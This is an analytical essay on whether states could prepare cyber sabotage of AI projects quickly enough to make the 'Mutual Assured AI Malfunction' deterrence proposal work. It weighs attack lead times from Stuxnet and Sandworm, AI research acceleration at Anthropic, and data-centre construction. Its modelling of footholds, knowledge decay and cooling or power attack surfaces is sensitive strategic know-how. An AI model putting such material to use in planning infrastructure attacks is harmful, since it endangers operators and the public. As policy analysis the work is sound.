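| Attacking a control system | Yes, in simulation | Claude failed to log in at Monterrey |
| Learning how a particular real plant works | No | None |
| Testing on physical equipment | No | None |
| Predicting the effect on the real target | No | None |

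The lack of defenders is the most important caveat to the success rates. A model that fails four times out of ten in a test can start again, but in a real network any of those failures might alert the victim, and the attacker could lose months of access. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and that its results apply to small, weakly protected networks that somebody has already entered. The Polish sites fit that description quite well, but the attackers there managed without much visible help from AI.

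The slow stages of an attack limit how much time AI can save. In the invented attack on a data centre's cooling plant, the attackers took eight months to get in, ten to learn how the plant worked and six to build the payload. Suppose AI cut the building to one month and halved the time to get in. The total would fall from 24 months to 15, and learning the plant would take up two thirds of it. To finish in less than a year, the attackers would also have to cut the learning to under seven months. That might be possible if they had spent much of the ten months sorting through stolen documents, but not if they had been waiting to see how the cooling performed in summer.

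On current evidence, the second position is stronger for a first attack that must reliably damage particular equipment. The first position is stronger when the attackers already know the plant or would accept a brief shutdown, and when the targets are made entirely of software, like those of fast16, because a model could then do much of the testing as well as the programming.

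## How fast AI projects cross thresholds and change their infrastructure

The attackers in the invented case would have needed 15 to 24 months to prepare. By then, the AI project might have passed the point at which they wanted to stop it, and its owner might have replaced some of the equipment they had studied.

A threshold here is a level of AI capability, or a step in AI development, that a rival state has decided it will not accept. States have said very little about where their thresholds would be. The closest substitutes are general measures of how fast AI is improving and the thresholds that AI companies set for themselves. Both suggest that a threshold that looks a year or two away could arrive much sooner, and that even the company developing the AI may find out late that it has crossed one. An AI project's buildings, and the cooling and power equipment in them, change much more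 slowly than its AI capabilities.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measure of AI progress. Like AISI, it measures a task's length by how long skilled people need to complete it, but it uses software tasks. Its main figure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

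METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days for models released since 2024. METR's earlier estimate, from data going back to 2019, was about seven months. Later estimates by others fall in between. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives roughly four months, and AISI got 4.2 months on a stricter measure that requires models to succeed 80 percent of the time. The choice of doubling time barely changes a two-month forecast, but it changes a two-year forecast enormously.

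| Period | Growth if horizons double every 89 days | Every four months | Every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.6 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 8 months | 6.6 times | 4 times | 2.2 times |
| 24 months | About 300 times | 64 times | 11 times |

The three periods roughly match the time Sandworm needed to study the control software for its October 2022 substation attack, the time it spent inside Ukrenergo in 2016, and the length of the Stuxnet programme. The bottom row assumes that a trend measured over about two years will continue for another two, which is uncertain.

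The measurements are also noisy. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 ranges from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of where it fails. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent speed-up of early 2026 was real. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that all the tasks involve software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks are unrealistic, since a computer can score them all and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. Both accept that horizons at 80 percent success follow a similar curve from a much lower starting point, so their objections concern how capable the models are more than how fast they are improving.

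Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* challenges the doubling time more directly, using data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI work inside the two companies. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, and AI can handle only much shorter pieces of it. At 80 percent success, the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's trend predicts. This is only four months of data from one company, and Naam notes that Anthropic has not released figures of the same quality. But if a state's threshold concerns what AI can do unsupervised in real research, the benchmark trend probably makes that threshold look closer than it is.

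### Thresholds that companies set themselves

OpenAI sorts its models' hacking ability into levels. A model at the High level removes obstacles to hacking on a large scale, while one at the Critical level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) records that the company first treated a model as High on 5 February 2026 (GPT-5.3-Codex) and first named one Critical on 1 September (GPT-6 Astra), just under seven months later.

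This is the time between two announcements, which may differ from the time between reaching the two capability levels. OpenAI applied the High label as a precaution, so a model may not have reached that level until later. The company also decides when to test and when to publish. On 7 August it gave some notice by saying it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Anyone waiting for that announcement had 25 days.

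In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. This figure is closer to what a rival state might worry about, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share does not measure how important each piece of work was.

It is also hard to extrapolate from two readings. If the share kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, Claude would lead half the work in February 2027. If it kept multiplying by the same factor, Claude would have passed that mark by October 2026. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates Anthropic's data to Claude leading the company's research by the middle of 2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.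 (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### How Anthropic came to meet its research threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic does not think such a model is close. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that models improve as much in one year as they would have in two. For the doubling to count, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

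Doubling the pace of progress is harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because researchers may still have to wait for experiments to finish. Anthropic's engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had earlier, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

In August 2026 the company thought it had not met the threshold. Its risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster but had not doubled the pace. The company was less confident of this than before because its task-based tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements (Benzinga, 2026). The published assessments changed quickly over the next three months.

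| Date in 2026 | Assessment |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report: faster, but by less than a factor of two |
| 22 September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5: at least 1.5 times faster |
| 26 October | Share prospectus: Anthropic may notice a significant acceleration only after it has happened |
| 2 November | Amended prospectus: this has happened before, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
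| 5 November | METR: about twice as fast, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2: this model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment: Anthropic has met the threshold |

The last two rows are compatible. As Zinner explains, the system card covers one model, while the 10 November determination is based on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

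METR's estimate is the best outside evidence. Its researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had access to internal data, unreleased models' scores and about 15 interviews. They found that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, but was very uncertain about that figure.

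The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. METR mentions both problems, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

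An earlier METR experiment produced much weaker results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, after volunteers had already made that training many times faster. Only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real progress, with gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent. A person needs roughly 16 hours to achieve a 1 percent gain, so the models' work was useful but modest. But the models in the experiment were less capable than those Anthropic was using internally by October.

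Forecasters had disagreed. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Thezvi now thinks AI could be less than a year away from fully developing its own successors. Naam reads the data from real workplaces as evidence against any such forecast.

The disagreement matters to a state that plans ahead. Suppose its analysts estimated in October 2025 that an AI project would cross a threshold in 24 months at its pace then. If the pace later rose by a factor of 1.3, the project would get there in about 18 months. At a factor of 1.9, METR's central benchmark estimate, it would take less than 13 months, and at a factor of three it would take eight.

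### Noticing a threshold late

Anthropic's filing describes much of its evidence on acceleration as "derived from lagging indicators". A benchmark score becomes available only after researchers have designed, trained and tested a model, so it reflects work they did months earlier. Because one high score could be a fluke, analysts also have to wait for several models before they can be confident that the trend has changed. In Anthropic's case, the benchmark line became steeper around October 2025, and METR published its estimate 13 months later.

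In its August report, the company had already recognised a speed-up in 2025 but was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused it. Crossing the threshold therefore depended on whether AI had caused the speed-up, as well as on whether there had been one.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. By its calculation, figures in the private version of the report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, almost exactly the required doubling. Yet most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Almost four months later, people with access to the company's own data were still unsure.

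A company can avoid some of the delay by acting on forecasts, and Anthropic's policy allows this. But forecasts can be wrong, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's, because the redactions also covered METR's information about expected future models. A company may also not be looking for the right warning signs. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

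A foreign government without a source inside the company has even less to go on. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, and they were part of the evidence for the acceleration. Someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the trend was otherwise unchanged. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* also cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the company held Mythos itself back from the public from February to June.

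A rival can therefore have very little warning time, which is the time between noticing that a project is nearing a threshold and the project crossing it. If the rival notices only after the crossing, it has no warning time. Spies could help by stealing internal scores, but METR's experience suggests that experts might disagree about what those scores mean.

A threshold defined as an event would be less ambiguous. A state could decide, for instance, that it won't accept the start of a certain training run, and spies might learn the planned date months ahead, but the company can still change it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company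 will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company can check when training was due to begin or when it actually begins.

### How quickly data centres grow

The best-known fast construction project is Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. That October, Nvidia, which supplied the chips, said the work had taken 122 days and that training had begun 19 days after the first rack of servers arrived. xAI says it took another 92 days to double the site from 100,000 chips to 200,000.

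Like the times for cyberattacks, these depend on when the count starts. xAI moved into a disused factory instead of constructing a building, and the 122 days presumably don't include finding the site or ordering the chips. The company also ran gas turbines on the site instead of waiting for a full grid connection. A 150-megawatt substation followed in the spring of 2025, months after the first 100,000 chips began running.

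Colossus 2, in the same city, is much bigger. xAI bought the warehouse for it in March 2025, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these sites, ranked it first among operating AI data centres, at about 946 megawatts. xAI therefore went from a warehouse to almost a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, in roughly 18 months. This fits Epoch's 2025 estimate that companies could build sites of this size in two years or less. But xAI builds unusually fast, and companies that start with an empty field or wait for a new power line may need longer.

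By November 2026, Anthropic had agreed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, while much of the rest extends as far as 2045. The company also reportedly agreed to spend $3.4 billion on gas-fired generators, which can reduce the time a site spends waiting for grid power. These commitments suggest that Anthropic expects to keep adding capacity for many years and to use some of it for almost two decades, though they don't show when any particular building will open.

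### Chips and training runs

Chips change faster than buildings. Nvidia said in 2024 that it would release a new design every year, but deliveries have been slower. Its Blackwell chips first shipped about two years after Hopper, and the next generation, Vera Rubin, began shipping around a year and a half later, in August 2026. Companies usually keep older servers running alongside new ones, and the largest cloud providers write off their servers over five or six years.

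A new generation of chips can force changes to the cooling. A typical rack of Hopper servers drew about 40 kilowatts, and fans could cool it. Nvidia's densest Blackwell racks draw about 120 kilowatts and need liquid cooling, so an operator who installs them in an older hall has to add pumps, pipes, heat exchangers and the controls that run them.

Training runs are shorter than the interval between chip generations. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the main training of its largest model stopped 466 times in one 54-day stretch, mostly without warning. Each time, Meta resumed from a saved copy of the unfinished model, and the chips still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. Anthropic's three unreleased models of 2026 finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. With gaps this short, either the company had several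 runs going at once or some of the models were further stages of training on a shared base.

#### Moving and splitting a run

Saved copies also let a company continue a run elsewhere. It can probably send a copy of even a very large model over a fast network connection within hours. Finding enough free chips at the other end and getting the training software to work on them takes longer. A company with spare capacity of the same type could perhaps move a run within days. If all its sites were busy, it would have to stop other work or wait for new capacity.

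A company can also train one model at several sites from the beginning. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across multiple data centres, according to its 2023 report, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it had done the same with GPT-4.5. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked new sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta to work on the same training jobs. INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, was trained in 2024 on machines across three continents. A leading AI project therefore need not depend on one building. However, these companies planned for several sites in advance, so their experience does not show how fast anyone could move a training run in an emergency.

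Anthropic is fairly well placed to move work around because it rents capacity from more than one supplier. Its suppliers include Google and Amazon, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. But these two companies design their own chips, which differ from each other and from Nvidia's. Moving a large run from one type of chip to another would take considerably more engineering than moving it between identical sites.

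### What makes an attacker's knowledge obsolete

Whether these changes matter to an attacker depends on which layer of the data centre the payload targets. The intervals here are approximate.

| Layer | How often it changes | What an attacker may have to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Code changes daily; Anthropic finished new internal models every month or two in mid-2026 | Access to the network, and any payload written for a particular version |
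| Chips and networking | New generation every one to two years; servers stay in use for about five or six | Payloads written for those devices |
| Cooling and power equipment | 10 to 15 years or more for the controls, apart from extensions and refits for new chips | Little in an unchanged hall; the device list and physical limits after a refit |
| Grid connection | Decades, apart from additions as the site grows | Least of all |

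Of the possible targets, software changes most often. Even though fast16 targeted commercial programs, its developers had to keep adapting it to different versions. An AI company can rewrite its own training code at any time, and its engineers now produce code much faster than they did a few years ago. An attacker would have to keep up with changes to that code until the payload activated.

Security work can also close off the attackers' way in. While it delayed its next model, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. Most were probably minor, but one fix could undo months of work by the attackers. This could disrupt an attack on any layer, because even attackers targeting the cooling plant usually have to go through the ordinary computer network.

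Knowledge of the cooling and power equipment lasts longer. If the operator doesn't refit a hall, drawings an intruder copied in 2024 may still be accurate in 2026. The main exception is a switch to liquid cooling, which changes how much heat the plant must remove and how quickly the chips overheat if cooling stops. Attackers would have to study the new system before they could predict what their payload would do.

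An extension to a data centre is less of a problem for attackers, but how much less depends on the payload. Stuxnet's valve attack might have failed if the layout of Natanz had changed, whereas Industroyer2 needed only a new list of devices. An attacker who expected a data centre to keep growing would do better with a payload like Industroyer2, though it would be less precise.

Unlike replacing equipment, moving a training run to another site leaves everything the attackers know about the old site correct. They could still stop the old site's cooling, but this would no longer stop the project they were targeting.

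#### Standard equipment

Companies that need many data centres quickly have a strong reason to repeat one design and buy the same chillers, controllers and power equipment for each. Using the same equipment at many sites helps attackers, as it did at the Polish wind and solar farms. If an AI company moved its training run to a site of the same design, attackers who had studied the first site would already understand the equipment at the second. They would still need access to the new site's network and the details of its devices, as Sandworm did for each new victim.

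More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News. But the drivers, operating systems and programming libraries that models run on change more gradually, and many companies share them. Someone who finds a flaw in a widely used library may be able to use it against several projects until someone else notices and repairs it.

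Rapid construction also gives attackers some openings. Designs circulate among suppliers before the building exists, and contractors carry laptops in and out, which is probably how the later versions of Stuxnet reached Natanz. A state could use the designs to study the equipment long before the site opened, though builders often depart from the drawings. It would still have to wait until the plant was running to observe how it operated. The attackers in the invented case spent ten months learning how their target ran, more than twice the four months xAI took to build the first stage of Colossus.

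## Whether sabotage of an AI project could be ready in time

A rival that wants to stop an AI project with a cyberattack has to finish its weapon before the project crosses the threshold, and the weapon has to work against the project as it exists by then. Published preparation times for attacks on power grids range from 16 days to 31 months. Whether any of these is short enough depends on how much warning the rival gets and how often the target changes. The best-known proposal for deterring AI projects with sabotage largely assumes that the weapon will be ready.

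### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time. A state that controlled a superintelligence, meaning an AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might dominate all the others, and a state that lost control of one might endanger everyone. Either outcome would threaten rivals' survival, so the three expect rivals to disable the project before it can lead to either. If every government can foresee this, none should dare to try to build a superintelligence.

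The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. A nuclear power threatens to strike back after an attack, but under MAIM the sabotage has to come before the rival finishes its AI, so a weapon that is six months late can't serve its purpose.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe measures. The first is espionage, and the second is covert sabotage of a training run, which they compare to Stuxnet. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on nearby power plants come next, followed by missile strikes and finally wider hostilities. They think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

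The paper's chapter on deterrence doesn't say how long sabotage takes to prepare. It refers to the "relative ease" of sabotage and says that states must assume rivals will disable their project before it nears completion. A table in the paper lists preparing cyberattacks on AI data centres as a well-defined technical problem, and defining thresholds and watching rival projects as open-ended political ones. Stuxnet fits this account poorly, since it took about two years and the delay it achieved is uncertain.

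They do advise states to expand their stock of such attacks in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, go further and suggest that this work is probably under way. They argue that military hackers don't need a crisis to start, because preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is their job even when little is at stake. If so, much of the lead time will have passed before anyone detects a dangerous project.

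The history of industrial attacks partly supports them. INCONTROLLER's developers built tools for widely used controllers before any known attack used them, and Sandworm was inside Ukrainian power companies months before the first blackout. But espionage like the Havex group's can go on for years without turning into an attack. An attacker with permission to prepare, or with a foothold somewhere, would still have much to do before it had a tested payload for a particular data centre.

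### Would there be months of warning?

The clearest threshold in the MAIM paper is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

Hendrycks defended the timing in a post on X, writing that a recursion "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes and disputes this in its essay *Refining MAIM*. The essay notes that others think a recursion would be too fast to identify and stop. It adds that waiting until fully automated researchers are deployed means reacting as late as possible, with little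 margin for error.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals would have plenty of time, because most projections have a recursion taking months to years, not the days or weeks that some critics think possible. But that depends on how much a rival has already prepared. Custom-built attacks have also taken months to years, so a state that starts preparing when the recursion starts could easily be too late. If a recursion turns out to be too fast, Hendrycks and Khoja would have states agree on earlier thresholds and inspect one another to enforce them.

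Noticing the threshold may be harder than reacting to it. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, contrasts AI progress with a missile launch, which is unmistakable and can be detected in time to respond. AI improves in small steps, none of which looks like an attack, so a project can keep advancing without giving its rival an obvious reason to act. Even if the work is public, a foreign government may misjudge what the AI can do.

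Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, adds that states will tend to watch chips, computing power and data centres because those are relatively easy to see. Better algorithms or more efficient training can matter as much but are much harder to detect by satellite. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. He worries that a state could see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, or could miss a real breakthrough until it was too late.

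Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure, and no rival seems eager to test where that threshold lies. They also say that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. These are reasonable defences of MAIM as a policy, but the people who have to prepare the weapon still need to know when it must be ready.

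The evidence from 2026 favours the critics on this point. Even METR's researchers, who had access to Anthropic's internal data, couldn't say confidently how much faster research had become, and foreign spies would probably know less. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, but MIRI considers this circular, because a state has to detect a violation before it can credibly threaten to punish one.

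In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, doubts that superintelligence will arrive at a single, detectable moment. He thinks it will come through many small advances, spread unevenly across fields and probably over a longer period than some people expect. If he is right, a rival could know for years that something important was happening, and have time to prepare an attack, but never learn when to launch it.

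### The head start

Suppose an attack takes L months to prepare and the rival gets W months of warning before the AI project reaches a threshold. If L is longer than W, preparation has to begin L − W months before the warning. For example, if the attack takes 19 months to prepare and the rival gets six months of warning, preparation has to begin 13 months before the warning.

| Lead time | Where the figure comes from | 3 months' warning | 6 months' warning | 12 months' warning |
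|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 months | Second Ukrainian blackout, counted from the emails of 2014 | Start 28 months before it | Start 25 months before it | Start 19 months before it |
| 19 months | First Ukrainian blackout, counted from the same emails | Start 16 months before it | Start 13 months before it | Start 7 months before it |
| 8 months | Sandworm's time inside Ukrenergo | Start 5 months before it | Start 2 months before it | 4 months to spare |
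| 2 months | Work on the control software for the October 2022 attack | 1 month to spare | 4 months to spare | 10 months to spare |
| 16 days | From the build of Industroyer2 to the planned blackout | About 2½ months to spare | About 5½ months to spare | About 11½ months to spare |

The attackers in these rows started from very different positions. Sandworm had already finished the payload in the 16-day case and had reached the control software in the two-month case. A state could plan on such short times only if it were already that far along with the AI project it wants to stop. For an experienced group that still has to break in, eight months is probably the most realistic figure. A newcomer should expect a time closer to those at the top of the table.

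A government can't spend all of its warning time on preparation, either. It has to check the intelligence and decide what to do, and the attack may need time to work. Version 0.5 of Stuxnet waited about a month before acting. If a state needs two months to prepare, one to decide and one for the sabotage to take effect, three months' warning is not enough, although the table shows a month to spare.

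The MAIM ladder makes this worse if states climb it one step at a time. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether a milder measure was enough, but the project continues in the meantime. A state that waited a month after each of three steps would use up a three-month warning.

Faster AI research would also give a rival less warning. With the speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic, a threshold that had looked 12 months away would arrive in a little over six, so an attack that takes eight months to prepare would be almost two months late. If the rival noticed only after the threshold was crossed, it would need to have started preparing the attack a full eight months before the crossing to have it ready in time.

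So a state that needs any of the longer lead times has to begin preparing before it has evidence of a threat. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the proposal, describes an emergency that begins when a nation is on the cusp of superintelligence. Starting to prepare sabotage at that point would be very late, even if it may be a good time to threaten it.

A state that starts early must also choose its target early. xAI bought the warehouse for Colossus 2 about 18 months before the site ranked as the world's largest operating AI data centre. To be ready by then, a state that needed 19 months to prepare an attack tailored to the site would have had to start before xAI owned the building. It could, however, have begun by studying the company, its suppliers and the equipment they were likely to install, and left the details of the site for later.

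### Knowledge that goes out of date

A head start has a drawback, because what attackers learn early may be out of date by the time they strike. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists among defenders' advantages that attacks take time and that defenders determine the digital terrain. The combination especially hurts slow preparations, since the defender can change the terrain while the attacker is still working.

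A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the operator makes changes that would disable the planned attack, such as replacing a device the payload was written for. The changes come at random, once every 12 months on average. In any one month the chance of such a change is then roughly one in twelve, and the chance of getting through 19 months without one is 11/12 multiplied by itself 19 times, or about 19 percent. If we divide the time into ever shorter steps instead of months, the result approaches

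exp(−L/12),

where L is the lead time in months. For 19 months this gives 21 percent. With a different average interval, T, the formula becomes exp(−L/T).

The table gives the chance that knowledge collected at the start, and never updated, is still usable when the attack is ready. The figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often AI data centres make changes that would disable an attack.

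| Lead time | Every 3 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months | Every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 months | Under 1% | 8% | 27% | 77% |
| 19 months | Under 1% | 21% | 45% | 85% |
| 8 months | 7% | 51% | 72% | 94% |
| 2 months | 51% | 85% | 92% | 98% |
| 16 days | 84% | 96% | 98% | Over 99% |

The three-month column might suit a payload that depends on an AI company's own training code, which engineers change daily, although most of those changes wouldn't hinder an attacker. The ten-year column is a better fit for the controls of a cooling plant that nobody refits. In the model, whether a 19-month preparation is hopeless therefore depends almost entirely on which equipment the payload needs to recognise.

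The assumption that changes come at random is also doubtful, because operators plan refits and order the equipment months ahead. If a disabling change came exactly every 12 months, a 19-month preparation would never finish in time, but a two-month preparation that began just after a change always would. An attacker who had stolen the refit schedule could do much better than the table shows.

Attackers also keep learning. If they gather knowledge evenly over 19 months and disabling changes come every 12 months on average, about half of it will still be accurate at the end, compared with 21 percent of what they learned on the first day. That may be enough to cause a crude stoppage. A precise payload, like the valve attack at Natanz, might fail if even a small part of the plant had changed.

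#### What a foothold saves

So far the attackers have either succeeded with their original knowledge or failed. If they stay inside the network, they can see each change and adapt to it, which takes the adaptation time instead of the full lead time. According to an essay published by CIRSD, a foreign-policy think tank, attackers can't launch a sophisticated cyberattack within hours or days against any but the worst-defended targets unless they have already infiltrated them.

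The same formula gives an estimate of how much a foothold helps. A weapon is ready at a given moment if the attackers have had time to adapt to the last disabling change. If adapting takes two months and disabling changes come every 12 months on average, the weapon is ready about 85 percent of the time. A state that had to repeat a 19-month preparation after each change would have a weapon ready only 21 percent of the time.

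The operator may discover the foothold. Suppose that happens once every 24 months on average, and that the attackers then need eight months before they can strike again, about as long as Sandworm spent inside Ukrenergo before the blackout. That alone would leave the attackers ready 72 percent of the time. If the two kinds of setback are independent, together they reduce that to about 61 percent. This could be acceptable to a state that only wanted a fair chance of disrupting a project, but it is a serious weakness in a deterrent that is supposed to make failure nearly certain.

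Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025 that security at most AI companies was remarkably lax, which would make footholds easy to keep. Since then, Anthropic has delayed a model and fixed thousands of internal security issues, and Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* reports that data-centre operators are more interested in protection and that some are building their own substations. Better security means attackers need longer to prepare, and the changes it forces make their knowledge of a target go out of date sooner.

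Some strategists want AI projects to become harder to sabotage. Mazarr proposes hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure so that nobody expects a first strike to work. Another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also relies on a more resilient AI sector. Hendrycks and colleagues would discourage such hardening, because MAIM depends on the projects staying vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

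### How far the comparison with industrial plants holds

These lead times all come from attacks on targets other than AI projects. An AI project may be easier to interrupt than a centrifuge plant but harder to delay for long.

#### Cruder attacks

Stuxnet's makers apparently wanted to damage machines slowly without anyone noticing. A state that only wanted to halt a data centre could skip much of the work this took. Attackers have stopped industrial equipment without a finished, custom-built weapon. An 11-day attack stopped a turbine at a Polish heat plant, and the Triton hackers accidentally shut down part of a refinery.

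Some researchers think AI data centres are exposed to even simpler attacks. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), an investigation by the consultancy Gladstone AI, claims that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. China makes some of the replacement parts and could delay shipping them. Harris and Harris redacted the details of the attack, so outsiders can't check whether it would work or how long it would take to prepare. If the claim is right, sabotage is easier than the lead times of industrial cyberattacks suggest.

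Force is quicker still for a state that already has the weapons. *Datacenters Are America’s National Security Blunder Vulnerable to Small Drones*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, reports that Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain in March 2026. According to the post, the strikes took down two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's Emirati region, although the groups are supposed to back one another up. The drones' operators needed no knowledge of cooling controls. But a nuclear-armed government might treat such an attack on its territory as the start of a war, which cyber sabotage is meant to avoid.

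#### The power supply

Sandworm's record is most relevant to a data centre's electricity supply. Substations near an AI site contain similar equipment to those in Ukraine, so an experienced group could reuse some of what it knows. The grid connection also changes more slowly than anything inside the building.

*From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review of how AI data centres use power, distinguishes attacks on a site's management systems from attacks on its power supply. Attacks on management systems mostly degrade service or cause malfunctions. Attacks on the grid or on the electronics that convert power for the chips spread faster and can make the whole system unstable. A very large data centre that behaves abnormally can also threaten the local grid.

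An attack on the grid may black out a city along with the AI project, which is a drawback for a state that wants a limited attack. The Ukrainian outages were also brief, and a site with its own gas turbines might not need the grid at all.

#### Several attacks at once

A state can prepare attacks on several sites and suppliers at the same time instead of depending on a single payload, which improves the odds considerably if any one attack would be enough. If five preparations each have the 21 percent chance of surviving 19 months, the chance that at least one survives is 68 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because all five might depend on the same company network, and one security review could end them together.

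If the project can continue at any site the attackers miss, they have to disable every site, and the chance of that falls as the number of sites grows. Even if each of five independent attacks had an 85 percent chance of working, the chance of all five working would be only 44 percent.

Mazarr raises a larger version of this problem in his objection to MAIM. He says the threat "just isn't credible", because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other country without nuclear weapons. Hundreds seems too many for a single company's training run, which may use only a few sites. But several American companies are developing frontier models, and a rival that stopped only the leader would gain at most the time the next company needed to catch up.

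#### A short outage buys a short delay

The analogy is weakest on recovery from a successful attack. A training run can resume from a saved copy, as Meta's did after hundreds of interruptions, whereas broken centrifuges have to be replaced. Wildeford and Delaney also expect developers to rebuild destroyed data centres or move training elsewhere.

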